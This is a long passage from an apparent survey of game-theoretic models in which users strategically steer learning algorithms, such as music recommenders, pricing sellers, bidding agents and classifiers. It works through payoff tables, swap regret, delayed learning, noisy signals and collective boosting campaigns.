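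Users can also organise. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) models groups that agree on a rule for editing their data before a firm trains on it, so they move first by design. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), users try to make a platform associate a chosen signal with a chosen label. With a million users, the theory guarantees a substantial effect if about 10% take part, and in the test just under 5% was usually enough. Those figures are specific to that task and may not carry over to music, but they suggest that a minority can lead. Listeners who all want calm music at work may also skip songs in similar ways without ever agreeing to.

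### Choosing a formulation

Four questions settle most cases.

| Question | Put the platform first if | Put the users first if |
|---|---|---|
| Who can commit? | It announces a rule and cannot easily change it | They keep up a habit long enough to show in the data |
| Who observes whom? | People learn the rule before they act | The learner records behaviour before it chooses what to show |
| Who adapts faster? | People adjust between changes to the rule | The learner retrains between changes in habits |
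| One decision or many? | A single decision settles the matter | Behaviour shapes a long series of recommendations |

A loan application belongs in the platform column on every row. A music service with many regular listeners who want calm music at work belongs in the other column. A newcomer to that service has no habits for the algorithm to learn, so an analyst should treat the way the algorithm interprets skips as fixed and ask how the newcomer would respond to it.

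To benefit from committing first, a leader must be able to predict the response. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies two players who both plan for the long run and each choose a learning algorithm. If one player knows the game completely, there is always an equilibrium in which that player earns what a Stackelberg leader would. If a player knows only part of the game, some games have no equilibrium that gives that player this payoff, however long the two interact. When both are uncertain, the less informed player sometimes does better.

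Albert and Dawkins (2025) reach a more optimistic result in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* A leader who doesn't know the follower's type can gain by learning about it over repeated play, even when the follower is fully strategic. The two results are compatible because a leader can improve without ever reaching the payoff that full knowledge would bring. Listeners, who know their own tastes, have to guess how a music service reacts, while the service knows its own objective but has to infer those tastes.

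A platform can change slowly in one respect and quickly in another. A music service may keep the same objective for years, such as maximising minutes listened, while updating its estimates of listeners every night. Listeners then follow the objective and lead the estimates. If the fixed rule is just to play whatever brings the most minutes given how people behave, listeners who respond to that rule choose the same behaviour as listeners who lead, so the two formulations agree.

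They differ when the platform can choose a different rule in advance and keep to it even when breaking it would bring more listening minutes. For example, it could promise that one skip will keep the singer away for the whole afternoon. When the learner needs three skips, redirecting it costs a listener 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. A promise that listeners believe lowers this to 0.8, but the platform loses some minutes from fans who skipped only because the phone rang.

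## Working out how far a patient user can lead a learning algorithm

How much listeners can gain by skipping the singer depends on how the service learns and how long the listeners are willing to wait. Game theorists measure the gain against the Stackelberg value, which is what the leader in a Stackelberg game earns per round by committing to the best strategy. If a listener skips the singer more than half the time, the singer's songs bring in fewer than five minutes on average, and a service that maximises minutes plays calm music instead. No song is worth more than 1 to this listener, so the Stackelberg value is 1 per song, compared with the 0.8 that a naive listener gets.

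A real service has to learn the listener's strategy from their behaviour. Its regret is the total it would have earned by always taking the single best action against the same sequence of behaviour, minus what it actually earned. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero as play goes on.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that in the long run a user can get as close as they like to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, under mild assumptions about the game. When a listener skips the singer six times in ten, the service gets a minute less on average from playing her than from playing calm music. If it kept playing her in a fixed share of songs, its regret would grow in proportion to the number of songs, which can't happen with a no-regret learner. So the listener eventually gets calm music almost all the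 time.

To lead the learner, the user has to know what it is trying to maximise. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a learner that behaves as if it had different payoffs and punishes the user for playing the Stackelberg strategy. This learner can still have no regret while driving the user away from that strategy, even if the user has received correct advice.

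### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

When the learner has only two options, as in the music example, Deng and colleagues show that the user can't do better than the Stackelberg value in the long run. With three options, the user sometimes can. In the table below, adapted from theirs, the user picks a row and the learner picks a column. The first number in each cell is the user's payoff and the second is the learner's.

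| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The user would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the user commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the user loses 2 per round. If the user plays Bottom exactly half the time, Right is as good as Middle for the learner, and the user averages 0 if the learner picks Right. Playing Top every time also gives the user 0, because the learner responds with Left. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

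Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the column that would have earned it the most so far. The user plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the rest.

| Rounds | User plays | Learner plays | Totals for Left, Middle and Right at the end | User earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

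The user earns 0.9 per round instead of 0. Middle does so badly in the first 500 rounds that its record takes the rest of the game to recover. Until then, the learner keeps playing Right, although Middle would be the best response to what the user is doing.

The learner ends with no regret. It earned 50 from Left, lost 50 when the user switched, and earned nothing from Right, so its total is 0. Playing Middle or Right in every round would also have earned 0, and playing Left in every round would have lost 450.

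This learner is a simplified example of a mean-based learner, which rarely chooses an action whose past total is far behind another's. Multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that makes an action exponentially more likely as its past total rises, is also mean-based. Such learners switch gradually, so the user loses something around each switch, but this loss is negligible when averaged over a long game. A recommender that ranks items by their entire listening history would have the same weakness.

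### Why low swap regret prevents this

Ordinary regret compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by playing the best single action for the whole game. Swap regret makes a separate comparison for each action the learner used. It takes all the rounds in which the learner played that action, finds how much more the best single replacement would have earned in them, and adds up these gains over all the actions. In the example, Middle would have earned 450 more in the rounds where the learner played Right, and no replacement would have improved on Left in the rounds where it played Left. The swap regret is therefore 450, even though the ordinary regret is 0.

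A no-swap-regret learner keeps this second quantity small as well. The user can play Bottom in only about half of the rounds where the learner plays Right, since otherwise the learner would gain by replacing Right with Middle. The user therefore averages at most 0 in those rounds. Left always gives the user 0 and Middle always gives −2, so the user can't beat the Stackelberg value of 0. Deng and colleagues prove that the user can't beat the Stackelberg value in any finite game. Their result for learners with two options follows, because a no-regret learner with two options also has no swap regret.

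*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) also sets out the converse. A learner is non-manipulable if its opponent gains nothing in the long run by varying their strategy over time. A no-regret learner is non-manipulable exactly when it has no swap regret. No other algorithm does better than such a learner against every possible opponent, which isn't true of some classic no-regret algorithms. A method that Blum and Mansour published in 2005 converts an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret.

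*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* points out two limits to this protection: the user's advantage may fade very slowly, and games with hidden types require stronger conditions than low swap regret. A recommender plays a game with hidden types when its listeners' preferences are unknown.

A user who faces several learners may be able to manipulate them jointly, even if each has no swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers this problem for sellers whose pricing algorithms all face the same marketplace owner. The researchers constructed algorithms that prevent joint manipulation, but these have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also proved that, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, no fast algorithms can prevent it in general. Earlier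 positive results for several learners covered only single-item auctions, the setting of *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026).

### What patience is worth

The user who earned 900 waited 550 rounds for the first payoff, and Deng and colleagues count every round equally. An impatient user would switch sooner and gain less. Suppose the user plays Top for k rounds and then Bottom for k rounds. Ignoring the short lag before the learner reacts, with discount factor d and effective horizon H, the plan is worth

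2H(d^k − d^(2k))

The gain from leading this learner is largest when d^k = 1/2, where it equals H/2, so it grows in proportion to how far ahead the user plans. With a horizon of 10 rounds, the user should switch after about 7 rounds, for a gain of about 5. With a horizon of 100, the user should switch after 69 rounds, for a gain of about 50.

The user can't gain by repeating the trick. By the end, Left has fallen so far behind that the learner would respond to Top with Right. The user would lose 2 in each round spent pushing Middle down again, as much as they would gain from a later round of Bottom.

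### Buyers who refuse good prices

In the table, the user loses only time by waiting, but users usually have to refuse something worth having. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, studied this in online advertising, where one advertiser may want thousands of slots a day from the same seller. The seller posts a price for each slot, and the buyer accepts or refuses. If the buyer refuses everything above a few cents, a no-regret seller learns that higher prices earn nothing and lowers its prices.

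This seller has no regret by the usual definition, because a low price was the best response to those refusals. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer. A truthful buyer accepts any price below what the slot is worth to them.

One of their algorithms, called Monotone, starts at a price of 1, multiplies it by a fixed factor β after every refusal, and never raises it. Refusing once more costs the buyer one purchase but lowers every later price. If a slot is worth v and many rounds remain, a buyer with horizon H does best to start accepting once the price is at most

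v / (1 + (1 − β)(H − 1))

and to accept from then on. For 10,000 rounds, the setting that Amin and colleagues recommend makes β equal to 100/101, a cut of about 1% per refusal. The table shows what happens when each slot is worth 0.5, so that a seller who knew this could earn 5,000.

| Buyer | Refusals before the first purchase | Price paid from then on | Seller's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 70 | 0.50 | about 50 |
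| Horizon of 10 rounds | 79 | 0.46 | about 480 |
| Horizon of 100 rounds | 139 | 0.25 | about 2,530 |
| Horizon of 1,000 rounds | 310 | 0.05 | about 4,560 |

A second algorithm, Phased, alternates between testing prices and using the best one it has found. Only the buyer's answers during the tests affect later prices, so a buyer who wants to mislead the seller has to refuse good offers throughout the tests. Longer tests make lying more expensive but leave the seller less time to use what it has learned.

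Amin and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm the seller uses, some buyer will cause strategic regret of at least one twelfth of that buyer's horizon. If the buyer doesn't discount at all, the horizon equals the number of rounds, so the average regret per round never approaches zero.

### Slowing the learner down

A seller can also make manipulation less attractive by reacting later. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turned this into a general method. Their learner ignores each response until D rounds have passed. Whatever a user does now can change nothing before then. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything after that point is worth at most

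d^D × H

to the user today. A rational user never gives up more than this in the present. To keep the sacrifice below a chosen amount ε, the learner needs a delay of about H × ln(H/ε) rounds. With a horizon of 10 and ε = 0.1, that comes to 47 rounds.

The learner can then treat each response as honest to within a small error, if its algorithm tolerates such errors. For pricing, Haghtalab and colleagues use a form of binary search. The seller keeps a range of possible values for the good and offers the price in the middle. It waits before updating the range, and meanwhile charges a lower price that the buyer has no reason to refuse. It then removes a quarter of the range instead of half, because a buyer whose true value is close to the test price may have lied.

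Algorithms that wait guarantee a loss that rises with the logarithm of the number of rounds, plus a term that depends on the horizon. Monotone's guaranteed loss rises with the horizon multiplied by the square root of the number of rounds, so waiting has the better guarantee in the long run. But waiting is expensive at first: with a horizon of 100, the first wait lasts about 600 rounds, and the seller gives the good away throughout it because it has learned so little beforehand.

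The method needs an estimate of the horizon. Haghtalab and colleagues show how to do without one for pricing and for security problems, such as guarding several targets against an attacker. They run several copies of the algorithm with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and combine what the copies learn, but this makes the loss larger.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

People increasingly leave repeated decisions to software. For example, an advertiser may tell a bidding agent what a click is worth and let it compete with other advertisers' agents. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that the advertiser can often do better by misreporting that value, even though the agent works for them.

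Kolumbus and Nisan analyse a meta-game between users, in which each user's only move is to choose what goal to report to their agent. The agents then play the underlying game many times, each minimising regret for the goal it was given, and each user receives the average payoff according to their true goal. The meta-game is called manipulation-free if it is a Nash equilibrium for every user to report truthfully.

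In one example, two firms sell the same product. Each firm's agent sets how much the firm produces, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity. Each unit actually costs a firm 1/2 to produce, but the agents receive only the costs that their owners report.

| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2 | 0.167 each | 0.667 | 0.028 each |
| Firm 1 reports 3/8, firm 2 reports 1/2 | 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.031 and 0.016 |
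| Both report 2/5 | 0.2 each | 0.6 | 0.020 each |

If firm 1 understates its cost, its agent produces more than is profitable at the current price, but firm 2's agent responds by producing less, and firm 1 earns more as a result. Reporting 3/8 gives firm 1 what it would earn as a Stackelberg leader. But firm 2 has the same incentive, and in the equilibrium of the meta-game both report 2/5. Both firms then earn less, and their customers pay less, than if both had told the truth.

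In this type of market, truth-telling is an equilibrium only if both firms have zero costs or if one of them would produce nothing when both are honest. Manipulation doesn't always hurt the users. In another game, where a player has a strategy that is best whatever the other does, both users end up better off by misreporting. In two-player games like matching pennies, where the players want opposite outcomes, each can gain by being the only one to misreport, but at the equilibrium of the meta-game they earn the same as if both had been honest.

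A platform can sometimes change the rules so that users have little to gain from misreporting. In companion work, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users can gain by misreporting to their agents even in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and honest bidding is normally optimal. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) proposes randomly mixing in a second type of auction so that an honest bid is strictly better than any other. The agents then learn to bid what their owners report, and the gain from misreporting shrinks towards zero as the number of auctions grows.

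### How hard the best manipulation is to find

The plan in the payoff table was easy to find because the learner had only three options. A mean-based learner's behaviour depends on a running total for each option, so planning against it means choosing a route through the possible combinations of those totals. Deng and colleagues described the problem this way in 2019 but left open how to solve it.

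Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that no fast algorithm can always come close to the best plan against multiplicative weights, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In the worst cases, the shortfall is a fixed amount per round, however long the game. Their proof builds games in which finding a good plan would solve a version of the travelling salesman problem, and it holds even when the learner changes very slowly.

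Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended the result to a wide class of mean-based learners and to users who can randomise in every round. They also found an exception in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a user can respond as well as possible to the learner's current behaviour, and the average shortfall vanishes over time. According to *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026), computing the best plan is hard even in zero-sum games, but the error the paper considers becomes negligible per round in a long game.

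A platform shouldn't count on this difficulty for protection. The hard games have many options, and the proofs concern the worst cases. Users also don't need the best plan to do well, since a fixed habit already earns them about the Stackelberg value. The results matter more to an analyst, who can usually compute this lower limit on what a user can gain but may have no practical way to compute the upper limit. If the learner has low swap regret, the two limits coincide, so computing the lower one is enough.

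Designers can sometimes avoid the problem. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) gives an efficient way to build the learning algorithm that performs best against the worst type of opponent it might face.

### What a slow learner costs honest users

Delay deters a buyer from refusing fair prices, but it also deters the listener from skipping the singer to get calm music. If one skip permanently replaces the singer with calm music, starting D songs later, skipping is worthwhile only when the later gains, worth 0.2 × H × d^D today, exceed the 0.8 given up. The table compares the longest delay at which skipping is still worthwhile with the delay that Haghtalab and colleagues' formula requires to keep any user from giving up more than 0.1.

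| Effective horizon | Longest delay at which an honest skip pays | Delay needed to prevent sacrifices above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 songs | 8 songs | 47 songs |
| 20 songs | 31 songs | 106 songs |
| 50 songs | 125 songs | 311 songs |
| 100 songs | 320 songs | 691 songs |

In every row, the delay that prevents manipulation is more than twice as long as the delay that stops the honest skip. Even a very patient listener would gain little by waiting that long. At ten minutes each, 47 sessions with the singer take nearly eight hours, so the calm music would start at the end of the working day.

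The method also assumes that short-sighted responses accurately show what users want. A buyer who considers only the current offer accepts any price below what the item is worth to them, and that value is what the seller wants to learn. But a listener who considers only the current song never skips the singer. The delay makes it pointless to sacrifice a song by skipping it, so the service doesn't get the evidence that would have corrected its mistake.

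Delay works least well against the most patient users, and, as Cen and colleagues object, it doesn't stop people who care about long-run payoffs at all. A learner with low swap regret can limit what these users gain without imposing a fixed wait. They can still steer the learner far enough to get the Stackelberg value, which for the listener at work means calm music nearly all the time.

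## Modelling noisy signals and users who exaggerate

The sellers in the pricing games see every refusal exactly as the buyer made it. A music service has noisier data. Someone who prefers calm music sometimes plays the singer anyway, a fan sometimes skips her because the phone rang, and the service can't distinguish these plays and skips from those that reflect taste. A user who wants to steer the service can only make the outcome they want more likely, and may exaggerate to increase its likelihood further.

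### The learner's belief as the state

The usual way to model this is to treat the learner's belief as the state of the game, meaning the only thing about the past that matters for the future. In the running example, each skip multiplies the odds that a listener prefers calm music by 6, and each time the listener accepts the singer, the odds are multiplied by 4/9. If the service kept playing her, ten typical songs from a listener who skips six times in ten would multiply the odds by about 1,800. Luck matters more over a few songs, since about one such listener in sixteen accepts the singer three times in a row, which lowers the estimated probability that they prefer calm music from 50% to 8%.

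Let m be the belief, a the user's plan (how often to skip, say), u the enjoyment this step and d the discount factor. The value to the user of facing belief m is

V(m) = max over a of [ u(a, m) + d × E V(m′) ]

where m′ is the next belief and E averages over chance. Enjoyment depends on m because the belief determines what the learner plays. A naive user maximises only u and ignores the second term.

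### Exaggerating when both sides want the same thing

Haupt and colleagues apply this idea to a platform that shares its users' interests completely. The platform commits to a rule for turning a user's record into a recommendation. In a first phase, the cold start, it shows a new user random items, and the user plans how often to consume each kind. The platform then sees the resulting counts, which are partly random, and recommends one kind of item from then on.

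Suppose 55% of a music service's new listeners are pop fans and 45% are calm listeners. Pop fans like all pop, calm listeners like 95% of calm music, and neither group likes the other's music. Both groups like 95% of film music. Playing a track the listener likes is worth 1, and playing one they dislike is worth −1. In the first phase, a listener who accepts a share a of some kind of music plays it a/3 times on average and has an e^(−a/3) chance of not playing it at all. The time after the first phase counts twice as much as the first phase.

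The service recommends calm music to anyone who has played a calm track or has played nothing at all, and pop to everyone else. A calm listener who simply plays what they like runs the risk of playing film music but, by chance, no calm music:

chance of being taken for a pop fan = (1 − e^(−0.95/3)) × e^(−0.95/3) ≈ 0.20

expected loss = 0.20 × 2 × 0.95 ≈ 0.38

Avoiding film music removes this risk but reduces enjoyment by 0.95/3, or about 0.32. So calm listeners avoid music they like, even though the service's only objective is to please them. They would have no reason to do this if the service could see their plans directly. They distort their record because it is noisy, and the service could too easily misread an honest one.

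The original version of this example has a sign error in its formula, which makes the "minority" about 58% of users for these tastes instead of 42%. Haupt and colleagues also wrongly conclude that minority users consume items of their own kind that they don't like. Under the stated rule, these users gain nothing by doing so, because a listener who avoids pop and film music gets calm music anyway. Pop fans do gain by over-consuming film music, but only about 0.0006.

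The corrected example also works only if the two groups are nearly equal in size. Calm listeners who avoid film music leave an empty record 73% of the time, compared with 52% for pop fans, so an empty record suggests a calm listener as long as calm listeners make up at least about 43% of the total. With fewer, the service would play pop to people with empty records, and avoiding film music would achieve nothing.

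### A distortion that sustains itself

A platform that assumes behaviour reflects listeners' true tastes concludes that calm listeners dislike film music, so it never learns that film music would suit nearly everybody. The table gives each listener's total enjoyment, with future enjoyment counted double.

| Outcome | Calm listener | Pop fan |
|---|---|---|
| Calm listeners avoid film music, and the service believes they dislike it | 2.22 | 1.61 |
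| The service ignores all records and recommends film music to everyone | 2.53 | 2.55 |
| Everyone plays what they like, and the service recommends film music when unsure | 2.53 | 2.58 |

Pop fans do worst in the first row because more than half of them happen to play nothing in the first phase and then get calm music.

The first and last rows are both stable. If everyone plays what they like, the service learns that both groups like film music and defaults to it whenever a listening record is unclear, so an honest record harms nobody. But once calm listeners avoid film music, playing it suggests that a person is a pop fan, so each calm listener does better by avoiding it.

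Haupt and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for two types of user. When users of one type distort their behaviour, each of them would do at least as well if all the others of that type stopped doing so. Every calm listener who avoids film music makes listening to it slightly stronger evidence of being a pop fan, which pressures the remaining calm listeners to avoid it too.

A platform that anticipates strategic behaviour does at least as well for its users as one that takes behaviour at face value, since it could always choose the rule the other would use. But to work out the best rule, it needs to know how common each type of user is, and most of its data comes from people who are already adapting. Haupt and colleagues suggest using likes, follows and "show me less" buttons, which users can press without giving up anything they want to watch. They go too far in saying that a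 platform can use this feedback without reasoning about strategy, because likes and dislikes changed most clearly in the music-player experiment, and people in two surveys described pressing "like" on things they didn't enjoy.

### Three remedies

The first remedy is to give a minority more weight than its share of users, so that the platform recommends its items more readily. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to worse recommendations for everybody else. In the music example, it could also hurt the minority. If calm listeners were 40% of the total, the bad outcome couldn't last, but it could if the service counted them as if they were 45%.

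The second is to promise to ignore some of what people consume, as though the service switched on a private mode whenever film music played. Nearly 30% of the TikTok users in their survey said a private mode would change what they watched. Calm listeners could then enjoy film music safely, but the service would lose some evidence. With film plays ignored, a record without pop or calm music more often belongs to a pop fan. If the service still assumed that calm listeners dislike film music, it would recommend pop to everyone with such a record, including over 70% of calm listeners. A calm listener's total would then fall from 2.22 to about 1.2. The promise works much better if the service ignores film music only when judging individuals and still counts it across all listeners, because it then learns that both groups like it.

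Such promises restrict what a platform can do, and a restriction can create new equilibria. An outcome may fail to be an equilibrium only because the platform would want to change its rule, and the restriction can rule out that change. Haupt and colleagues' argument that these promises can never make matters worse wrongly assumes that restrictions never create new equilibria.

The third remedy is to choose the first items more carefully. Ideally they would be both well liked and informative, but film music is well liked because it doesn't divide people, which also makes it less informative about their tastes. If the service replaced it with equal amounts of extra pop and calm music, the chance that an honest calm listener plays at least one calm track would rise from 27% to 38%, but the listener's enjoyment of the first phase would fall from 0.63 to 0.48.

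Waiting longer before deciding may be simpler. If the first phase were three times as long, a calm listener who avoided film music would lose 0.95 to prevent an expected loss of 0.45, so avoiding it would no longer be worthwhile. In practice a platform keeps learning after the first phase, which should also weaken the incentive to exaggerate, though Haupt and colleagues don't model this.

### Buyers who hide what they would pay

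Calm listeners exaggerate because they want the service to recognise them, but people who expect a firm to use information against them understate their preferences. *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (Bonatti and Cisternas, 2020) studies shoppers whose purchases feed a score that other sellers use to set prices. A big purchase today suggests a high willingness to pay and can raise the price tomorrow.

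An earlier draft, Bonatti and Cisternas's *Ratings-Based Price Discrimination* (2017), sets this up in continuous time. In separate steps, it works roughly like this:

recorded purchase = actual purchase + random error

new score = (1 − f) × old score + recorded purchase

Here f is the share of the score that fades at each step. A buyer of type θ who pays price p for each of q units gets utility (θ − p)q − q²/2, and θ drifts over time. Each seller sees only the score, estimates θ from it, and sets a price.

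For example, suppose a buyer with θ = 10 deals with two sellers in turn. Neither seller has any costs, and the first expects θ to be 10. A seller does best by charging half its estimate of θ, so the first charges 5, and a naive buyer buys 5 units. Now suppose each extra unit on record raises the second seller's estimate by 0.4, and so its price by 0.2. A buyer who plans to buy about 5 units from the second seller then loses 1 for every extra unit bought from the first. At a price of 5, a strategic buyer therefore buys 4 units instead of 5.

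If the first seller expects this, it lowers its price to 4.5, and the buyer takes 4.5 units. The buyer's gain from the first purchase rises from 12.5 to 14.6. So a buyer can benefit from being tracked, even though the second seller uses the information to charge more. Bonatti and Cisternas find that this happens for people whose willingness to pay is high on average, because the discount applies to many units. Naive buyers only lose from being tracked, since they don't cut their purchases and sellers have no reason to offer them a discount.

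Sellers would like to limit this hiding. Bonatti and Cisternas show that sellers do better by committing to a score that gives old purchases more weight than the most accurate score would. Such a score is a less accurate measure of what a buyer is currently willing to pay, so prices react less to it at first. Buyers then hide less, and their purchases become more informative.

Buyers also need to see their scores. *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (Liberty Street Economics, 2022) explains that a buyer who can see the score can recognise an unusually high price and refuse it. If the score is hidden, the buyer takes a high price as a sign that prices will stay high, expects to buy little in future, and so has less reason to hold back now. Sellers take advantage by making prices respond more strongly to the score, and strategic buyers can end up worse off than naive ones. Telling people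 that firms score them, without showing them the scores, may therefore do harm.

### Noise that discourages gaming

Noise leads calm listeners to distort their signals, but it can reduce distortion by people who want a favourable decision whether or not they deserve it. A bank's applicants are an example of such people. The bank publishes a cut-off of 0.9 to screen out applicants who score below 0.4, which places some burden on the qualified ones.

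Suppose the bank instead lends at random, with a probability that rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.15 to 1 at a score of 0.65. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score by 0.1 costs 0.2. That increase improves the chance of a loan by at most 0.2, so nobody gains by raising their score.

| Rule | Correct decisions | Effort by qualified people, per applicant | Correct decisions minus effort |
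|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0.9 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Random lending between 0.15 and 0.65 | 87.5% | 0 | 0.875 |

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* proves that, for a broad class of costs, at least one of the best rules by the measure in the last column gives nobody a reason to change their features. Randomness can improve accuracy when the bank has no room to raise its cut-off. In one example, applicants have one of two scores, the half with the lower score are unqualified, and moving up costs 0.5. Any rule without randomness is right half the time. Accepting everyone with the high score and a random half of those with the low score is right 75% of the time.

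Such a rule is hard to keep to. Once nobody games, every score is genuine, and the bank would make fewer mistakes by switching to a sharp cut-off of 0.4. Applicants who expect the switch will start gaming again. Besides, few people would accept a lender that decides between identical applicants at random.

Making the scores themselves noisier avoids the first problem, because the bank can't remove the noise afterwards. A regulator could do this by limiting which information lenders may see. The paper gives examples in which one of two equally qualified groups can game the scores more easily, and the right amount of noise makes decisions equally accurate for both. In some examples, it also raises overall accuracy. These are constructed cases with a single feature, so they show that noise can help but not how often it would.

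### Which group noise favours

Noise doesn't affect all users equally, even if nobody acts strategically. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) considers a well-meaning platform that observes each user's taste with some error and chooses between majority and minority items. When the platform is unsure what a user likes, it recommends the majority item.

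If the errors are symmetric, meaning that each group is as easily mistaken for the other, minority items never get more than the minority's share of recommendations. The next table applies Haupt's model to a 30% minority and bell-shaped errors. It gives typical error size relative to the distance between the two groups' tastes.

| Typical error | Minority items, as a share of recommendations | Minority users served correctly | Majority users served correctly |
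|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 72% | 92% |
| 1 | 17% | 36% | 91% |

With asymmetric errors, minority items can get anything from none of the recommendations to twice the minority's share of users. The upper limit holds because the platform recommends minority items to people with a given record only if at least half of them belong to the minority, so at most one majority user gets these recommendations for each minority user who does.

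Haupt's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences*, points out that users themselves may create such an asymmetry when they take costly steps to make their tastes clearer. In the extreme case of the calm listeners, avoiding film music ensures that the service always serves them calm music, while it serves only 48% of pop fans correctly. Calm music gets 74% of recommendations although only 45% of listeners prefer it. An auditor who looked only at these shares might conclude that the service favours calm listeners, even though those listeners would be better off if none of them had to avoid film music.

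### Users who coordinate to help others

In the models so far, users distort their behaviour for their own benefit, and no single user has enough influence to change what the platform learns about a whole group. Fedorova and colleagues model users who act together to change what other people see. On TikTok, for example, readers have organised to interact more with books by marginalised authors, whom they believe the algorithm suppresses.

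In this model, the platform predicts each user's taste from other users' tastes, using a large table of users and items. It can't learn every entry, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the table. A small group with unusual tastes forms a weak pattern, and if the platform discards it, the group's members get popular items they don't like.

Suppose 100 users give a popular book a rating of 1, and nine others give a 1 only to a niche book. The strength of each pattern, called its singular value, is here the square root of the number of users, so the strengths are 10 and 3. If the platform discards any pattern weaker than 4, the nine readers never get their book. Now suppose some of the 100 users rate the niche book 0.9 to help them.

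| Users who boost the niche book | Strength of the second pattern | What the nine readers get |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | The popular book |
| 40 | 4.9 | The niche book |
| All 100 | 2.2 | The popular book |

Forty helpers are enough, and they still get the popular book because they rate it higher. But if all 100 join in, the platform treats the two books as a single taste shared by nearly everybody and again overlooks the niche readers. In the general theory, too, a boost must be strong enough to bring the niche pattern over the threshold without making the helpers look like niche readers. Fedorova and colleagues give an algorithm for finding such a boost. It needs estimates of quantities that users can't easily observe, but it tolerates moderate errors in those estimates.

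A successful boost benefits the platform, even if users intend it as a protest. It makes recommendations more accurate and increases total engagement, which the platform may use to measure success. This result depends partly on the model leaving out the downside for helpers, who spend time on things they don't enjoy.

The researchers also simulated a boost with data from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model on the records of 85,238 readers to predict which two of four new young-adult books a reader would shelve. For the boosted versions, they altered the records of 80% of the readers who liked the most popular books, adding to each a shelved book by one of ten little-read authors and interactions with some of those authors' earlier work.

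Before the change, the model picked the target books for between 7% and 58% of the test readers who had actually shelved them, depending on the author. Afterwards, it picked them for at least 90% of those readers. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%. These percentages are based on only 10 to 26 readers per author, and the results don't show how often the model would recommend these books to people who don't want them. Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers, but Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller numbers to work too, because the effect was so large.

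## Computing how far ahead a user must plan to redirect the algorithm

Whether a listener benefits from skipping a tempting song depends on how far ahead they plan and how much worse that song is than the one they want. The two-system model by Kleinberg and colleagues helps with the second factor because it assigns a value to the time a user spends under system 1's control.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p, the probability that an item hooks system 1, the content's moreishness. In the earlier example with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user's net benefit reaches zero at p = 5/6. Engagement also peaks there, with an average visit of 10 items, twice as long as the user wants. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero net benefit, because at any lower level the user would still accept slightly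 more moreish content.

Moreish content isn't always bad for users, since it may also be more valuable. If v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, the benefit rises to a peak of about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then falls to zero at p = 0.90. Content can also hold people for too long without being moreish, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

These users can protect themselves only by leaving or staying away. Shirali's model, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, lets users refuse a particular item and so influence what the algorithm shows them next.

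### Two items and several types of user

At each step the learner offers item a (the singer) or item b (calm music), and system 2 accepts or refuses. If it accepts, system 1 decides how long to stay, and the learner's reward is the number of minutes the user stays. If system 2 refuses, the learner and the user both get nothing. All users stay longer with the singer, but some types value calm music more and others value the singer more.

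Each type, as a leader, commits to a strategy that sets a fixed probability of accepting each item. The learner takes these probabilities as given. It starts with a belief about how common each type is, updates that belief by Bayes' rule after every answer, and maximises total minutes, discounted by its own discount factor.

Shirali treats everything between one decision by system 2 and the next as a single item. This slightly simplifies the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which system 2 returns whenever system 1 loses interest. The user needs to know only the average value of an acceptance, and the learner needs only its duration.

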